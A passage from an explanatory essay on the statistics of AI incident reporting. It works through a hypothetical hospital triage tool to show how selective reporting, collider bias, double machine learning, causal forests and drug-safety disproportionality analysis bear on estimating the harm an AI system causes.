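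A different provision, Article 55, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents involving those models to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI informed the office about the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required that report but may not require one for similar incidents in future. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That might ease some of the fear McGregor describes, but it would not necessarily stop a claimant from seeking the underlying documents in court.

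California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. Mengesha and colleagues explain that both laws apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and only to catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. A triage tool that made 310 additional missed diagnoses more likely would almost certainly fall outside both laws.

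Researchers disagree about whether other countries have similar requirements. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists both China and the EU as having adopted a mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no AI-specific mandate outside the EU, California and New York.

The public may see little of what companies file. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report to national authorities, which notify the Commission, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found no public disclosure requirement in the California or New York laws either. Even an analyst with full access to the EU filings would see only harms that someone had already linked to AI, because Article 73 doesn't require companies to report similar harms that occurred without AI or the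 number of times a system worked properly.

### How uneven reporting changes the relative risk

Imagine that the hospital's analyst has something better than an incident database. The analyst knows how many visits took place with and without the tool, and receives reports of missed diagnoses from both groups. The reports are incomplete, but all of them are true. The probability that a visit leads to a reported miss is then the probability of a miss multiplied by the reporting rate for that group:

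with the tool: risk with the tool × reporting rate with the tool

without the tool: risk without the tool × reporting rate without the tool

Dividing the first line by the second gives a simple result:

relative risk in the reports = true relative risk × reporting ratio

The reporting ratio is the reporting rate for harms that involved the AI system divided by the rate for similar harms that did not. If it equals 1, incomplete reporting does not bias the estimated relative risk. A hospital whose staff reported only 4% of misses both with and without the tool would still get the right relative risk on average, although it would badly underestimate the number of patients harmed.

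Now suppose people report 10% of the misses that involved the tool, perhaps because software errors interest journalists, and 4% of the others, a reporting ratio of 2.5. The data then include 186 of the 1,860 misses with the tool and 38 of the 950 without it.

| Visits | Reported misses with tool | Reported misses without tool | Relative risk in reports | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
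| Severe | 168 of 70,000 | 24 of 30,000 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Mild | 18 of 30,000 | 14 of 70,000 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| All, ignoring severity | 186 of 100,000 | 38 of 100,000 | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Adjusting for severity removes the confounding and lowers the estimated relative risk from 4.9 to 3.0. The remaining error comes from who reported what, so more information about the patients' condition will not remove it. From this estimate, the analyst would attribute two-thirds of the misses among the tool's patients to the tool, when the correct share is one-sixth.

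The analyst could not detect this error from the output. With 224 reports, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 4.3, which excludes the true value of 1.2. With a hundred times as many visits and reports, the interval would narrow to about 2.9 to 3.1, making the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

Selective reporting can also make a tool look safer than it is. If staff were embarrassed about the tool or afraid of a lawsuit, they might report 3% of the misses that involved it and 4% of the others. The reporting ratio would be 0.75, the relative risk in the reports would be 0.9, and a tool that harms patients would appear to protect them. Press interest in AI increases reporting and corporate secrecy reduces it, so an analyst can't assume that the bias exaggerates harm. Without outside evidence that bounds the reporting ratio, even the direction of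 the effect is uncertain.

Uneven reporting can also make a tool's relative risk appear to differ between groups of patients when it does not. Suppose people report 10% of severe misses when the tool was involved and 4% when it was not, but report 4% of mild misses in either case. If the true relative risk is 1.2 in both groups, the reports would show 3.0 for severe patients and 1.2 for mild ones. A hospital might then restrict the tool to mild cases because of a difference that comes only from reporting.

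The formula assumes that there are no false reports. Staff used the tool and made the right diagnosis in 98,140 visits. If even 0.1% of those visits led to a mistaken complaint, there would be 98 false reports in addition to the 186 true ones. The rarer the real harm, the more a given rate of false reports distorts the estimate. The AIID is vulnerable to this problem because it records allegations without independently checking every claim.

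A database restricted to AI incidents would give an analyst less data than this example does. It would contain at most the 186 reports that involve the tool, without the 38 reports from the other visits or the two totals of 100,000 visits. Even an analyst who knew that the reporting ratio was exactly 2.5 would therefore have no relative risk to correct.

### Collider bias

Researchers often try to work around the missing totals by comparing entries with one another, for example by asking whether incidents with one kind of system are more often fatal than incidents with another. This approach can introduce collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make those two appear related when they are not.

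Reporting is a collider if both AI involvement and a patient's death make a missed diagnosis more newsworthy. Suppose 20% of missed diagnoses in the hospital are fatal, with or without the tool, and people report 18% of the fatal ones in both groups. Among the misses that patients survive, people report 8% of those that involved the tool and 0.5% of the rest. These rates produce the same 186 and 38 reports as before.

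| | With tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|
| All missed diagnoses | 1,860 | 950 |
| Fatal | 372 (20%) | 190 (20%) |
| Reported missed diagnoses | 186 | 38 |
| Reported and fatal | 67 (36%) | 34 (89%) |

The tool does not make errors less deadly, but an analyst who saw only the reports would conclude that errors made with it are much less deadly than ordinary ones. An ordinary miss that the patient survives hardly ever makes the news, so the reports from the group without the tool consist almost entirely of deaths.

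This false association depends on the pattern of reporting. If AI involvement had multiplied the reporting rate by 2.5 for fatal and non-fatal misses alike, the share of deaths in the reports would have been too high, but equally so in both groups. Comparing those shares would then have been sound, but the relative risk of a missed diagnosis would still have appeared to be 3.0 instead of 1.2. Journalists probably don't follow this pattern, because a death can make a story newsworthy even without AI involvement.

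Selective reporting may also explain why Richards and colleagues found that AIID incidents with an identifiable developer or deployer do not show better accountability, and that many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. News outlets may cover a trivial failure by a famous company, but they usually cover a failure by an unknown one only if it is shocking. If trivial incidents rarely deserve a formal response, famous companies would look unresponsive in the database even if they answered serious incidents more often than anyone else. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics and that the patterns they found may not represent AI incidents in general.

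An analyst can introduce the same bias by adjusting for too many variables. For instance, the harm and the system's fame both influence the number of news articles attached to an entry, so adjusting for that number could create a false association between them. Machine learning does not prevent this, because selecting variables by how well they predict does not separate confounders from colliders. Analysts have to make that distinction from knowledge of how the data were produced.

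### Do stable biases cancel out over time?

Mengesha and colleagues offer a more hopeful argument. They concede that reports miss most harms, but maintain that "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out" when an analyst compares two periods and measures both in the same way. The arithmetic supports them, because the three factors that determine the expected number of records also determine how it changes:

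change in records = change in exposure × change in harm per unit × change in reporting rate

Each change is the later value divided by the earlier one. If the reporting rate is the same in both periods, the last term equals 1 and disappears. An analyst who knows the exposure can then recover the trend in harm without knowing whether the database contains 1% of harms or 50%.

The same logic applies to the relative risk. Suppose the hospital's reports show an adjusted relative risk of 3.0 in the first year and 2.5 in the second, after an update to the tool. If the reporting ratio was stable, the true relative risk fell by a sixth, but the analyst still wouldn't know its value in either year. A fall from 1.2 to 1.0 would mean that the update had made the tool harmless, while a fall from 3.0 to 2.5 would mean that the tool still multiplied the risk of harm by 2.5. A regulator who wants to know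 how much harm a deployment causes needs the relative risk itself, which a stable reporting bias still distorts even though it doesn't affect the proportional change between years.

Small changes in publicity can also distort the trend. Suppose the update eliminated all the additional harm, so that misses among the tool's patients fell from 1,860 to 1,550. Suppose also that a lawsuit in the same year made journalists a little more alert, and the reporting rate for these misses rose from 10% to 12%. There would be 186 reports in both years, and the hospital would see no improvement. If the reporting rate had risen to 15%, reports would have increased by a quarter even though the update had eliminated the additional harm.

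The argument works only if any change in reporting is small relative to the change in harm. That assumption is reasonable when harm increases tenfold in a few months, but much less so when harm differs by 10% or 20%, as it often does between one version of a product and the next.

The history of the databases gives little reason to expect stable reporting. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which they attribute to a limitation in data collection rather than a true decline in incidents. Reports then rose sharply in 2023, with a large increase in those related to ChatGPT. Comparing the two years would therefore mix any real change in harm with a recovery in data collection and a surge of press interest. Earlier, coverage of robot accidents had fallen while coverage of self-driving cars kept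 growing.

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds similar shifts in the OECD's data. It sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes, some of which take up a growing share of coverage, while others come and go or decline. Part of this surely reflects real changes in how AI systems affect people, but news data alone can't show how much, because a new kind of harm and a new fashion in journalism would change coverage in the same way.

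Editors can change the measurements too. The October 2026 edition of the AIID guide allows a coordinated campaign and one of the events within it to have separate entries if both are useful and well documented. That may make the database more informative, but it could also raise the count of influence operations without any new operation. Mengesha and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed measurement protocol, so this change violates their condition without showing an error in their arithmetic.

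False reports don't cancel even when their number is constant, because they add to the count instead of multiplying it. If the hospital received 98 false reports each year while true reports fell 17%, from 186 to 155, the total would fall only 11%, from 284 to 253.

The total number of records can mislead even when the reporting rate for each kind of harm stays constant. Suppose a database captures 10% of crashes and 0.1% of harms in private conversations. In a year with 1,000 of each, it would gain 101 records. If crashes fell to 500 the next year and private harms rose to 5,000, it would gain 55, so records would fall by nearly half while harms almost tripled. A count of all the incidents linked to a company can mislead in this way. Asking about one narrowly defined harm at a time, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend, guards against the problem.

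## How does double machine learning adjust for confounders?

Stratifying by severity recovered the tool's effect in the hospital example, but stratification becomes unworkable with many covariates. Double machine learning (DML) uses predictions instead of groups. Algorithms use the covariates to predict how likely staff were to use the tool on each patient and how likely a missed diagnosis was. The analyst then estimates the tool's effect from the differences between these predictions and what actually happened.

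The calculations below start from the hospital's complete records and only later replace the true misses with reported ones.

### Two predictions and a regression

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, introduce the method with a "partially linear" model:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Y is 1 for a missed diagnosis and 0 otherwise, D is 1 if staff used the tool, and X is the set of all covariates. We want to estimate θ, the amount by which the tool changes the risk of a miss. The function g(X) is the covariates' contribution to that risk, and m(X) is the probability that staff use the tool on a patient with those covariates. The model is only partially linear because both functions can take any shape, while the tool adds the same θ to every patient's risk. U is the part of Y that the tool and covariates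 don't explain, and V is the part of D that the covariates don't explain.

The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Predict the outcome from the covariates alone, ignoring whether staff used the tool. Call this prediction ℓ(X).
2. Predict the use of the tool from the covariates, which gives m(X).
3. Subtract each prediction from what actually happened, leaving the remainders Y − ℓ(X) and D − m(X).
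4. Regress the first remainder on the second. The slope is the estimate of θ:

θ = sum of (D − m(X)) × (Y − ℓ(X)) / sum of (D − m(X))²

In the hospital, the overall miss rate is 2.28% for severe patients and 0.53% for mild ones, and staff use the tool on 70% and 30% of them. A good algorithm would learn those four numbers, leaving these average remainders:

| Group | Visits | Tool use minus prediction | Miss rate minus prediction (percentage points) |
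|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with tool | 70,000 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 2.4 − 2.28 = 0.12 |
| Severe, without tool | 30,000 | 0 − 0.7 = −0.7 | 2 − 2.28 = −0.28 |
| Mild, with tool | 30,000 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.53 = 0.07 |
| Mild, without tool | 70,000 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0.53 = −0.03 |

Over all 200,000 visits, the formula's numerator is 105 and its denominator is 42,000, so the estimate is 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.14 to 0.36). This is the correct average effect, since the tool adds 0.4 points for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones. The crude difference between patients with and without the tool was 0.91 points (1.86% − 0.95%), so severity accounted for more than two-thirds of it.

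With one yes-or-no covariate, stratification makes the same adjustment in just two lines. Double machine learning is more useful when X includes a hundred covariates, because the four steps stay the same and only the predictions get harder.

### Why two predictions are better than one

We would overstate the tool's harm if we took the simpler approach of predicting the risk from the covariates, subtracting that from the outcome, and comparing what is left between visits with and without the tool. Prediction algorithms pull their predictions towards the average to avoid treating chance patterns as real ones, a practice known as regularisation. They would therefore underestimate the risk of severe patients. Most severe patients were triaged with the tool, so the comparison would wrongly attribute the missed risk to the tool.

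DML also subtracts the predicted use of the tool. If that second prediction is right, the remaining variation in tool use has nothing to do with severity, and the missed risk no longer falls mainly on the tool. If both predictions are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of the two errors, which is much smaller than either. The hospital data show the difference when every prediction moves part of the way towards the average:

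| Predictions pulled towards the average by | Estimate with one prediction | Estimate with DML | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.267 | 0.252 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.283 | 0.258 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.316 | 0.281 | 0.25 |

Halving the prediction errors halves the bias of the simple method but cuts the bias of DML to about a quarter. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality, after the same Jerzy Neyman who introduced potential outcomes. Formally, DML chooses θ so that the following expression, called a score, averages zero:

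[Y − ℓ(X) − θ(D − m(X))] × (D − m(X))

At the true values, the derivative of that average with respect to either prediction is zero. Small errors in ℓ or m therefore have only a second-order effect on the estimate.

Orthogonality allows the analyst to use flexible algorithms, even though their prediction errors usually shrink more slowly than ordinary sampling error, which shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), where n is the number of observations. If the errors of both predictions shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and eventually becomes negligible relative to sampling error. The analyst can then compute a standard confidence interval as if the predictions had been perfect.

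Algorithms don't always meet this condition. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, point out that no known method learns fast enough to meet it when the true function depends on many covariates and has no simplifying structure. They add that random forests, a popular choice, may learn too slowly on such data with settings close to the usual defaults.

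### Why the analyst splits the data

A flexible algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and fit the data too closely. If a visit that ended in a missed diagnosis was in its training data, it may predict that miss almost perfectly, leaving a remainder close to zero. The analyst would then have subtracted part of the tool's effect along with the influence of the covariates.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst randomly divides the visits into, say, five parts, trains the algorithms on four of them and calculates remainders for the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been left out of training once, so every visit contributes to the estimate, but its predictions always come from algorithms trained on other visits.

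The random division slightly affects the estimate, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median. Ahrens and colleagues did this in a study of how a hospital stay affects patients' own medical spending. For one group, with 176 hospitalised people and 228 others, five divisions gave estimates from $3,204 to $3,486. That range is tolerable, at about 30% of the standard error, but a much larger one would have suggested that the sample was too small.

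Ahrens and colleagues also tested how much orthogonality and cross-fitting each matter, using simulated data based on 9,915 American households. In these data, eligibility for a workplace pension plan increased savings by a known amount, about $6,889. Across 10,000 simulated data sets, DML was off by $47 on average, and 94.5% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. Without cross-fitting, the average error tripled to $142. Two methods that used cross-fitting but lacked orthogonality were off by $595 and $756. Orthogonality clearly mattered more than cross-fitting here, but in another simulation, with 200 mostly useless predictors, leaving out cross-fitting made the results very poor.

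### When the effect differs between people

The partially linear model assumes that the tool adds the same risk for everyone, which is false in the hospital. DML still found the right average, but only because both groups happened to get the same weight. *Estimating Representative Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (Lal and Chou, 2025) shows that regressing one remainder on the other gives the most weight to people whose chance of receiving the treatment is closest to 50%. The weight is m(X) × (1 − m(X)), which is 0.21 for both groups in the hospital (0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7). If staff had used the tool on 90% of severe patients, the weight for severe patients would have fallen to 0.09 and the estimate to 0.19, even with perfect predictions and an unchanged average effect of 0.25.

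Chernozhukov and colleagues offer a different formula for this situation, the doubly robust score. The algorithm now predicts each patient's risk twice, once with the tool, g(1,X), and once without it, g(0,X). The analyst calculates the following for every visit and takes the average:

g(1,X) − g(0,X) + D(Y − g(1,X)) / m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0,X)) / (1 − m(X))

The first two terms are the predicted effect of the tool. The other two correct it using the prediction errors on actual visits. Dividing by m(X) or 1 − m(X) gives more weight to patients who are rare in their group, such as mild patients triaged with the tool.

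"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right if either the risk predictions or the predictions of tool use are right. Suppose the risk predictions ignored severity and were 1.86% for every visit with the tool and 0.95% for every visit without it. The first two terms would give the crude difference of 0.91 points, but the corrections would subtract 0.36 and 0.30, leaving 0.25. If the risk predictions were right and the predictions of tool use were wrong, the corrections would average zero and the estimate would again be 0.25. If both ignored severity, the estimate would be 0.91.

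The same formula gives the average risk if staff always used the tool, 1.5%, and if they never did, 1.25%. Their ratio is the relative risk of 1.2. A regulator interested in the 310 additional misses that occurred needs the average effect on patients triaged with the tool, which is 0.31 percentage points. Chernozhukov and colleagues provide a similar score for estimating this effect.

### What happens when the outcome is a report

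All of this assumed that the hospital knew about every missed diagnosis. Suppose instead that the analyst has complete data on visits, severity and tool use but learns of a miss only if somebody reports it. As before, people report 10% of the misses that involved the tool and 4% of the others.

| Visits | Reported misses with tool | Reported misses without tool | Difference (percentage points) | True effect |
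|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.24% | 0.08% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Mild | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

DML now converges on 0.10 points, with a confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.13, which excludes the tool's true effect on misses. DML estimates the effect on whatever outcome the analyst supplies, which here is reported misses. Using the tool does raise the chance that a visit leads to a reported miss by 0.10 points, partly because it causes more misses and partly because people report more of them.

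The direction of the error depends on the measure. The difference in risk is too small (0.10 points instead of 0.25) because most misses are never reported, while the relative risk is too large (3.0 instead of 1.2) because reporting is uneven. Dividing by the overall reporting rate doesn't fix the estimate. If an analyst knew that people report about 8% of all misses and divided by that figure, the estimated effect would be about 1.25 points, five times the true one. Econometricians have versions of DML for outcomes that they observe for only some people, but these require further assumptions about whose outcomes go unobserved.

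### What the method assumes

Even with good predictions, a comparison is causal only under certain assumptions. Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation*, list the standard ones: the treatment is well defined, one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, the data include all confounders, and everyone could have either received the treatment or not. Each of these assumptions may not hold for AI incidents.

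**DML assumes that all confounders are measured.** If the hospital had never recorded severity, DML would return the crude 0.91 points with any algorithm. Machine learning makes it practical to adjust for hundreds of covariates, which improves the odds of including the right ones, but it cannot adjust for something nobody recorded, such as an experienced nurse's impression that a patient "looks grey", which might lead the nurse to consult the tool. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) stresses that the data cannot directly test this assumption, so researchers have to defend it using their knowledge of the subject. They can, however, calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

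Incident records can't meet the assumption that all confounders are measured, and even a company's own logs may not. A chatbot provider knows what its users typed, but it rarely knows whether they had attempted suicide before they opened an account. A past attempt surely affects both how they use the chatbot and what happens to them.

Double machine learning requires overlap, which means that each kind of patient must have some chance of being triaged with the tool and some chance of being triaged without it. If staff used the tool on 99% of severe visits, the doubly robust score would multiply the prediction error from each severe visit without the tool by 100. The estimate of how half of the hospital's patients would have fared without the tool would then depend on about 20 missed diagnoses in 1,000 visits.

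Many AI systems have no overlap because companies release them to everyone at once. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, no comparable group kept the old one by default. The date perfectly predicts which model a user got, so an analyst who includes it as a covariate cannot compare users of the two models. Leaving out the date creates apparent overlap, but the estimate then includes the effects of everything else that changed that month, such as the wider access to crisis hotlines. A staggered release would be much more informative because some users would still have the old model while others had the new one.

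Double machine learning usually assumes **no spillovers**, meaning that using the tool on one patient doesn't affect another patient's outcome. But if the triage tool moves one patient up the queue, another waits longer. Some of the harm could then fall on the comparison group, people triaged without the tool, and make the tool look safer than it is. The problem is worse for deepfakes and scams, whose victims may never have used the system. Researchers can sometimes deal with spillovers by comparing whole hospitals or towns, but this leaves far fewer observations, because a hospital with 200,000 visits then counts as one.

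**The treatment should be well defined**, so "used the triage tool" should mean the same thing on every visit. Pooling different versions of the tool breaks this assumption, and so does pooling night staff who follow its ranking with day staff who overrule it. Some incident records don't name the product.

The theory also assumes a large sample. With 2,000 visits instead of 200,000, the hospital would expect about 28 missed diagnoses, and the confidence interval would run from roughly −0.85 to 1.35 points, so the tool could be preventing many misses or doubling them. Most deployments in the AI Incident Database have fewer than 28 known harms.

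Small samples can also introduce bias. Xiang and colleagues ran standard DML on a partly simulated data set often used to test such methods, and found that its errors did not centre on zero. They were arguing for their own modified version, which had an average error about 30% lower than the best competitor's on partly simulated and real data, but we would expect this bias from the theory.

### Causal forests

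A hospital may care less about the average than about which patients the tool harms. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed causal forests to answer that question. The target is the effect for people with particular covariates x:

τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with X = x

A causal tree repeatedly splits the patients into smaller groups, for example first by severity and then by age. In each final group, called a leaf, the tree subtracts the average outcome without the tool from the average outcome with it. If the patients in a leaf are similar enough, this comparison works like a small randomised experiment. A forest grows many trees on random subsets of the data and averages their estimates, because it is rarely clear which tree is best. With the hospital's complete records, a forest should estimate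 an effect of about 0.4 points for severe cases and 0.1 for mild ones.

Anyone who searches enough subgroups will eventually find one where the tool looks terrible by chance. Wager and Athey therefore require "honest" trees, which use some of the data to choose the groups and the rest to estimate the effects within them. They proved that, with honest trees and under some technical conditions, the estimates have valid confidence intervals in large samples.

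Causal forests still need overlap and measurements of all confounders, and they work poorly for rare harms. In a leaf of 100 mild patients, we would expect less than one missed diagnosis, so most leaves would show no effect and a few would show a very large one. Causal forests also can't separate uneven harm from uneven reporting. If people reported 10% of misses that involved both the tool and a severe patient, but 4% of all other misses, the forest would estimate an effect of 0.16 percentage points in severe patients and 0.004 in mild ones. The tool would appear 40 times as harmful to severe patients as to mild ones, when it is actually four times as harmful.

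### Different algorithms, different answers

In DML, the analyst chooses the prediction algorithm, and that choice can determine the result. Ahrens and colleagues demonstrated this with 258,352 job postings from Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They estimated how much faster workers take up a task when it pays more. The covariates included the text of each posting, which a language model converted into numbers. Twelve reasonable algorithms applied to the same data gave effects ranging from −3.9 to 2.1. An effect of −3.9 would mean that raising pay by 1% shortens the wait for a worker by nearly 4%, while an effect of 2.1 would mean that it lengthens the wait by about 2%.

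Both extremes came from neural networks that predicted badly and had standard errors above 3, so they are less alarming than they look. Three versions of gradient-boosted trees, which were far better at predicting both pay and waiting time, gave a small effect of between −0.04 and −0.06. However, three random forests gave about −0.19, roughly three to five times as large, and the only sign of trouble was their weaker predictions, since their standard errors showed no obvious problem.

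Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying a varied set of algorithms, checking how well each predicts data it hasn't seen, and publishing the results. They describe DML as "not a panacea". Their advice would matter in a dispute over whether an AI system harmed people, because a company and its critics could each pick an algorithm whose estimate suited them. Agreeing on the algorithms and checks before anyone sees the estimates would make that harder.

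### Using text as a covariate

Much of the information about an AI incident is in prose. Language models can turn a document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, and DML can use those numbers like any other covariates. For example, a paramedic's notes on how ill a patient looked might stand in for a severity score that the hospital never recorded.

Dawoud and El-Shamy (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried this on artificial data in which the text contained confounding information missing from the ordinary columns. DML came within 1% of the true effect when neural networks made the predictions, but its estimate was still 24% too high with tree-based algorithms, which had performed best on MTurk. The approach can therefore work when the text contains the information the analyst needs, but real notes may not contain it. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect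 Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) proves that adjusting for text alone gives biased estimates when the text leaves out some of the necessary information about a patient.

An embedding can also lose information that the text contained. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, give an exact formula for the resulting bias, which is again an average product of two errors. The lost information causes one error in predicting the outcome and another in the weights that balance the two groups. An embedding that preserves everything relevant to staff's use of the tool therefore causes no bias, even if it predicts missed diagnoses poorly. However, the analyst can't reliably check from the embedding and the outcomes whether any of that information is missing. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues advise reporting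 a range of effects based on how much relevant information the embedding could plausibly have lost.

Text can also eliminate overlap by revealing the treatment. If a triage note includes the phrase "AI score 2", the embedding will show almost perfectly who was triaged with the tool. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines a closely related problem, in which the treatment is itself a feature of the text, and finds that masking the treatment before creating the embedding improves overlap and reduces bias. A hospital could similarly delete every mention of the tool, but indirect clues, such as a standard phrase that the software inserts, might remain.

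The most serious danger is text written after the harm. Suppose the hospital's staff write an incident narrative for every missed diagnosis and for no other visit, and an analyst includes the narratives among the covariates. The algorithm would predict every outcome perfectly from whether a visit had a narrative. That would leave no variation in outcomes for the tool to explain, so DML would estimate its effect as exactly zero. Real narratives would usually reveal the outcome less completely, which makes the bias harder to notice and its direction harder to guess.

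Automated selection of covariates makes this mistake more likely. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021), in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*, show that DML is very sensitive to even a few "bad controls", variables that an analyst should leave out, such as colliders and consequences of the treatment. The algorithm tends to select these variables because they often correlate strongly with the treatment or the outcome. In some of their simulations, DML lost its entire advantage over a simpler method that selects covariates only by how well they predict the outcome.

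Excluding everything written after the harm is necessary but not enough. A nurse's note that says "low priority, can wait" comes before the missed diagnosis, but it may reflect the tool's advice. Adjusting for it would remove the part of the tool's effect that works through that advice, which is probably most of it. The hospital could safely adjust for text written before staff consult the tool, such as the ambulance crew's notes or a referral letter. The narratives in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor don't qualify, since people wrote them after the alleged harm or near miss, and usually because of it.

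## What can be inferred from incident reports alone?

Double machine learning can't run on an incident database alone. Every entry describes an alleged harm or near harm, so the outcome hardly varies and there is nothing for the covariates to predict. Drug regulators have a similar problem because doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports when someone falls ill after taking a medicine, but nobody reports the patients who took it and felt fine. Researchers in drug and vaccine safety have spent decades working out what they can learn from reports of harm without a matching sample of unharmed people.

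The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million adverse event reports a year in seven databases, which it began merging into the Adverse Event Monitoring System in March 2026. The FDA warns users of the new system that a report doesn't establish causation, because the illness under treatment or another drug may have caused the event. Nobody has verified the contents, and many reports are duplicates or incomplete. The FDA also says the reports cannot show how often an event occurs and by themselves "are not an indicator of the safety profile of a product". The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a disclaimer that the data alone cannot "compare event rates between products".

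Drug reports usually name the product and describe the reaction in standard medical terms, which is more than many AI incident records offer. Even with millions of these reports, the FDA can't compare the safety of two drugs, so nobody should expect to compare the safety of two chatbots using a few thousand news stories.

### Disproportionality analysis

Drug safety analysts most commonly use disproportionality analysis to find products that account for an unusually large share of the reports of one harm. With a hypothetical database of 685 AI incident reports, an analyst could use this method to check whether one chatbot is overrepresented in reports of self-harm.

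| | Reports of self-harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 15 | 70 |
| All other systems | 60 | 540 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

reporting odds ratio = (15 / 70) / (60 / 540) = 1.9

Analysts often flag a combination of product and harm if it has at least three reports and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1 (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The interval here is about 1.04 to 3.6, so the chatbot would narrowly qualify.

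The method is attractive because it needs no exposure figure. If the chatbot had twice as many users, both 15 and 70 would double and the ratio would stay at 1.9. The chatbot's general fame cancels out in the same way. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, but this doesn't affect the ratio if the extra coverage is spread evenly across a company's different harms.

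The same cancellation would hide a product that was twice as dangerous in every respect. It too would have 30 reports of self-harm and 140 of other harms, and its ratio would still be 1.9.

Publicity about one particular harm doesn't cancel out of the ratio. If news coverage of a lawsuit doubles the self-harm reports from 15 to 30 and leaves the other 70 unchanged, the ratio rises to 3.9, with an interval of about 2.3 to 6.4. The chatbot would then look clearly dangerous even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Drug researchers call this notoriety bias, and Cutroneo and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio before and after the publicity.

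Publicity about a competitor has the opposite effect. If a scandal at another company added 60 self-harm reports to the second row, the first chatbot's ratio would fall from 1.9 to 0.96 and the signal would disappear.

Confounding is a problem here too. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs attract reports of pancreatitis whether or not they cause it. To reduce this confounding, an analyst can compare each drug only with other diabetes drugs. An analyst could likewise compare a companion chatbot popular with troubled teenagers only with similar chatbots. But such comparisons can hide real harm. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart, which may look normal next to other cancer drugs because many of them also damage the heart.

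The method does not avoid collider bias either. In the earlier hospital example, death and AI involvement each made a missed diagnosis more newsworthy. The reporting odds ratio for death in that example would be 0.07, although the true odds ratio is 1.

Disproportionality is therefore a poor guide to the size of a risk. Several studies have compared it with relative risks from clinical trials and epidemiological research, and Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to weak. They advise against using it to rank products. Many researchers do so anyway, or write as if they had established a cause. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) complain in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that such misreadings cause unjustified alarm and obscure true signals.

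The method is much better at identifying what experts should investigate. It can detect a rare reaction that clinical trials missed, and clinicians can then read the individual reports to judge whether the drug is a plausible cause. Each quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals that it is still evaluating.

Disproportionality works best for events that seldom happen without a drug, such as torsade de pointes, an unusual heart rhythm. Common events like heart attacks are easier to study in ordinary health records. Similarly, an AI incident database should be good for detecting harms that were rare before AI, such as court filings that cite invented cases. It is poorly suited to detecting missed diagnoses, since the hospital had 950 of them in visits without the tool.

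### Which groups report more than their share?

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of people who use the same system, whereas disproportionality analysis compares products. For example, a public body might collect complaints about one lender's loan algorithm to find out whether it harms some groups more than others. The body must know each group's share of all applicants. It then tests whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of applicants, where β is a threshold the body chooses.

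A group could exceed the threshold because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. It can be calculated for one group or for everyone, and it includes false reports. Since a group's over-representation equals its reports per member divided by reports per person overall, it follows that:

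over-representation = group's relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall report-to-incidence ratio)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for the reporting ratio, but here "relative risk" means the group's risk of harm divided by the average risk among everyone who uses the system.

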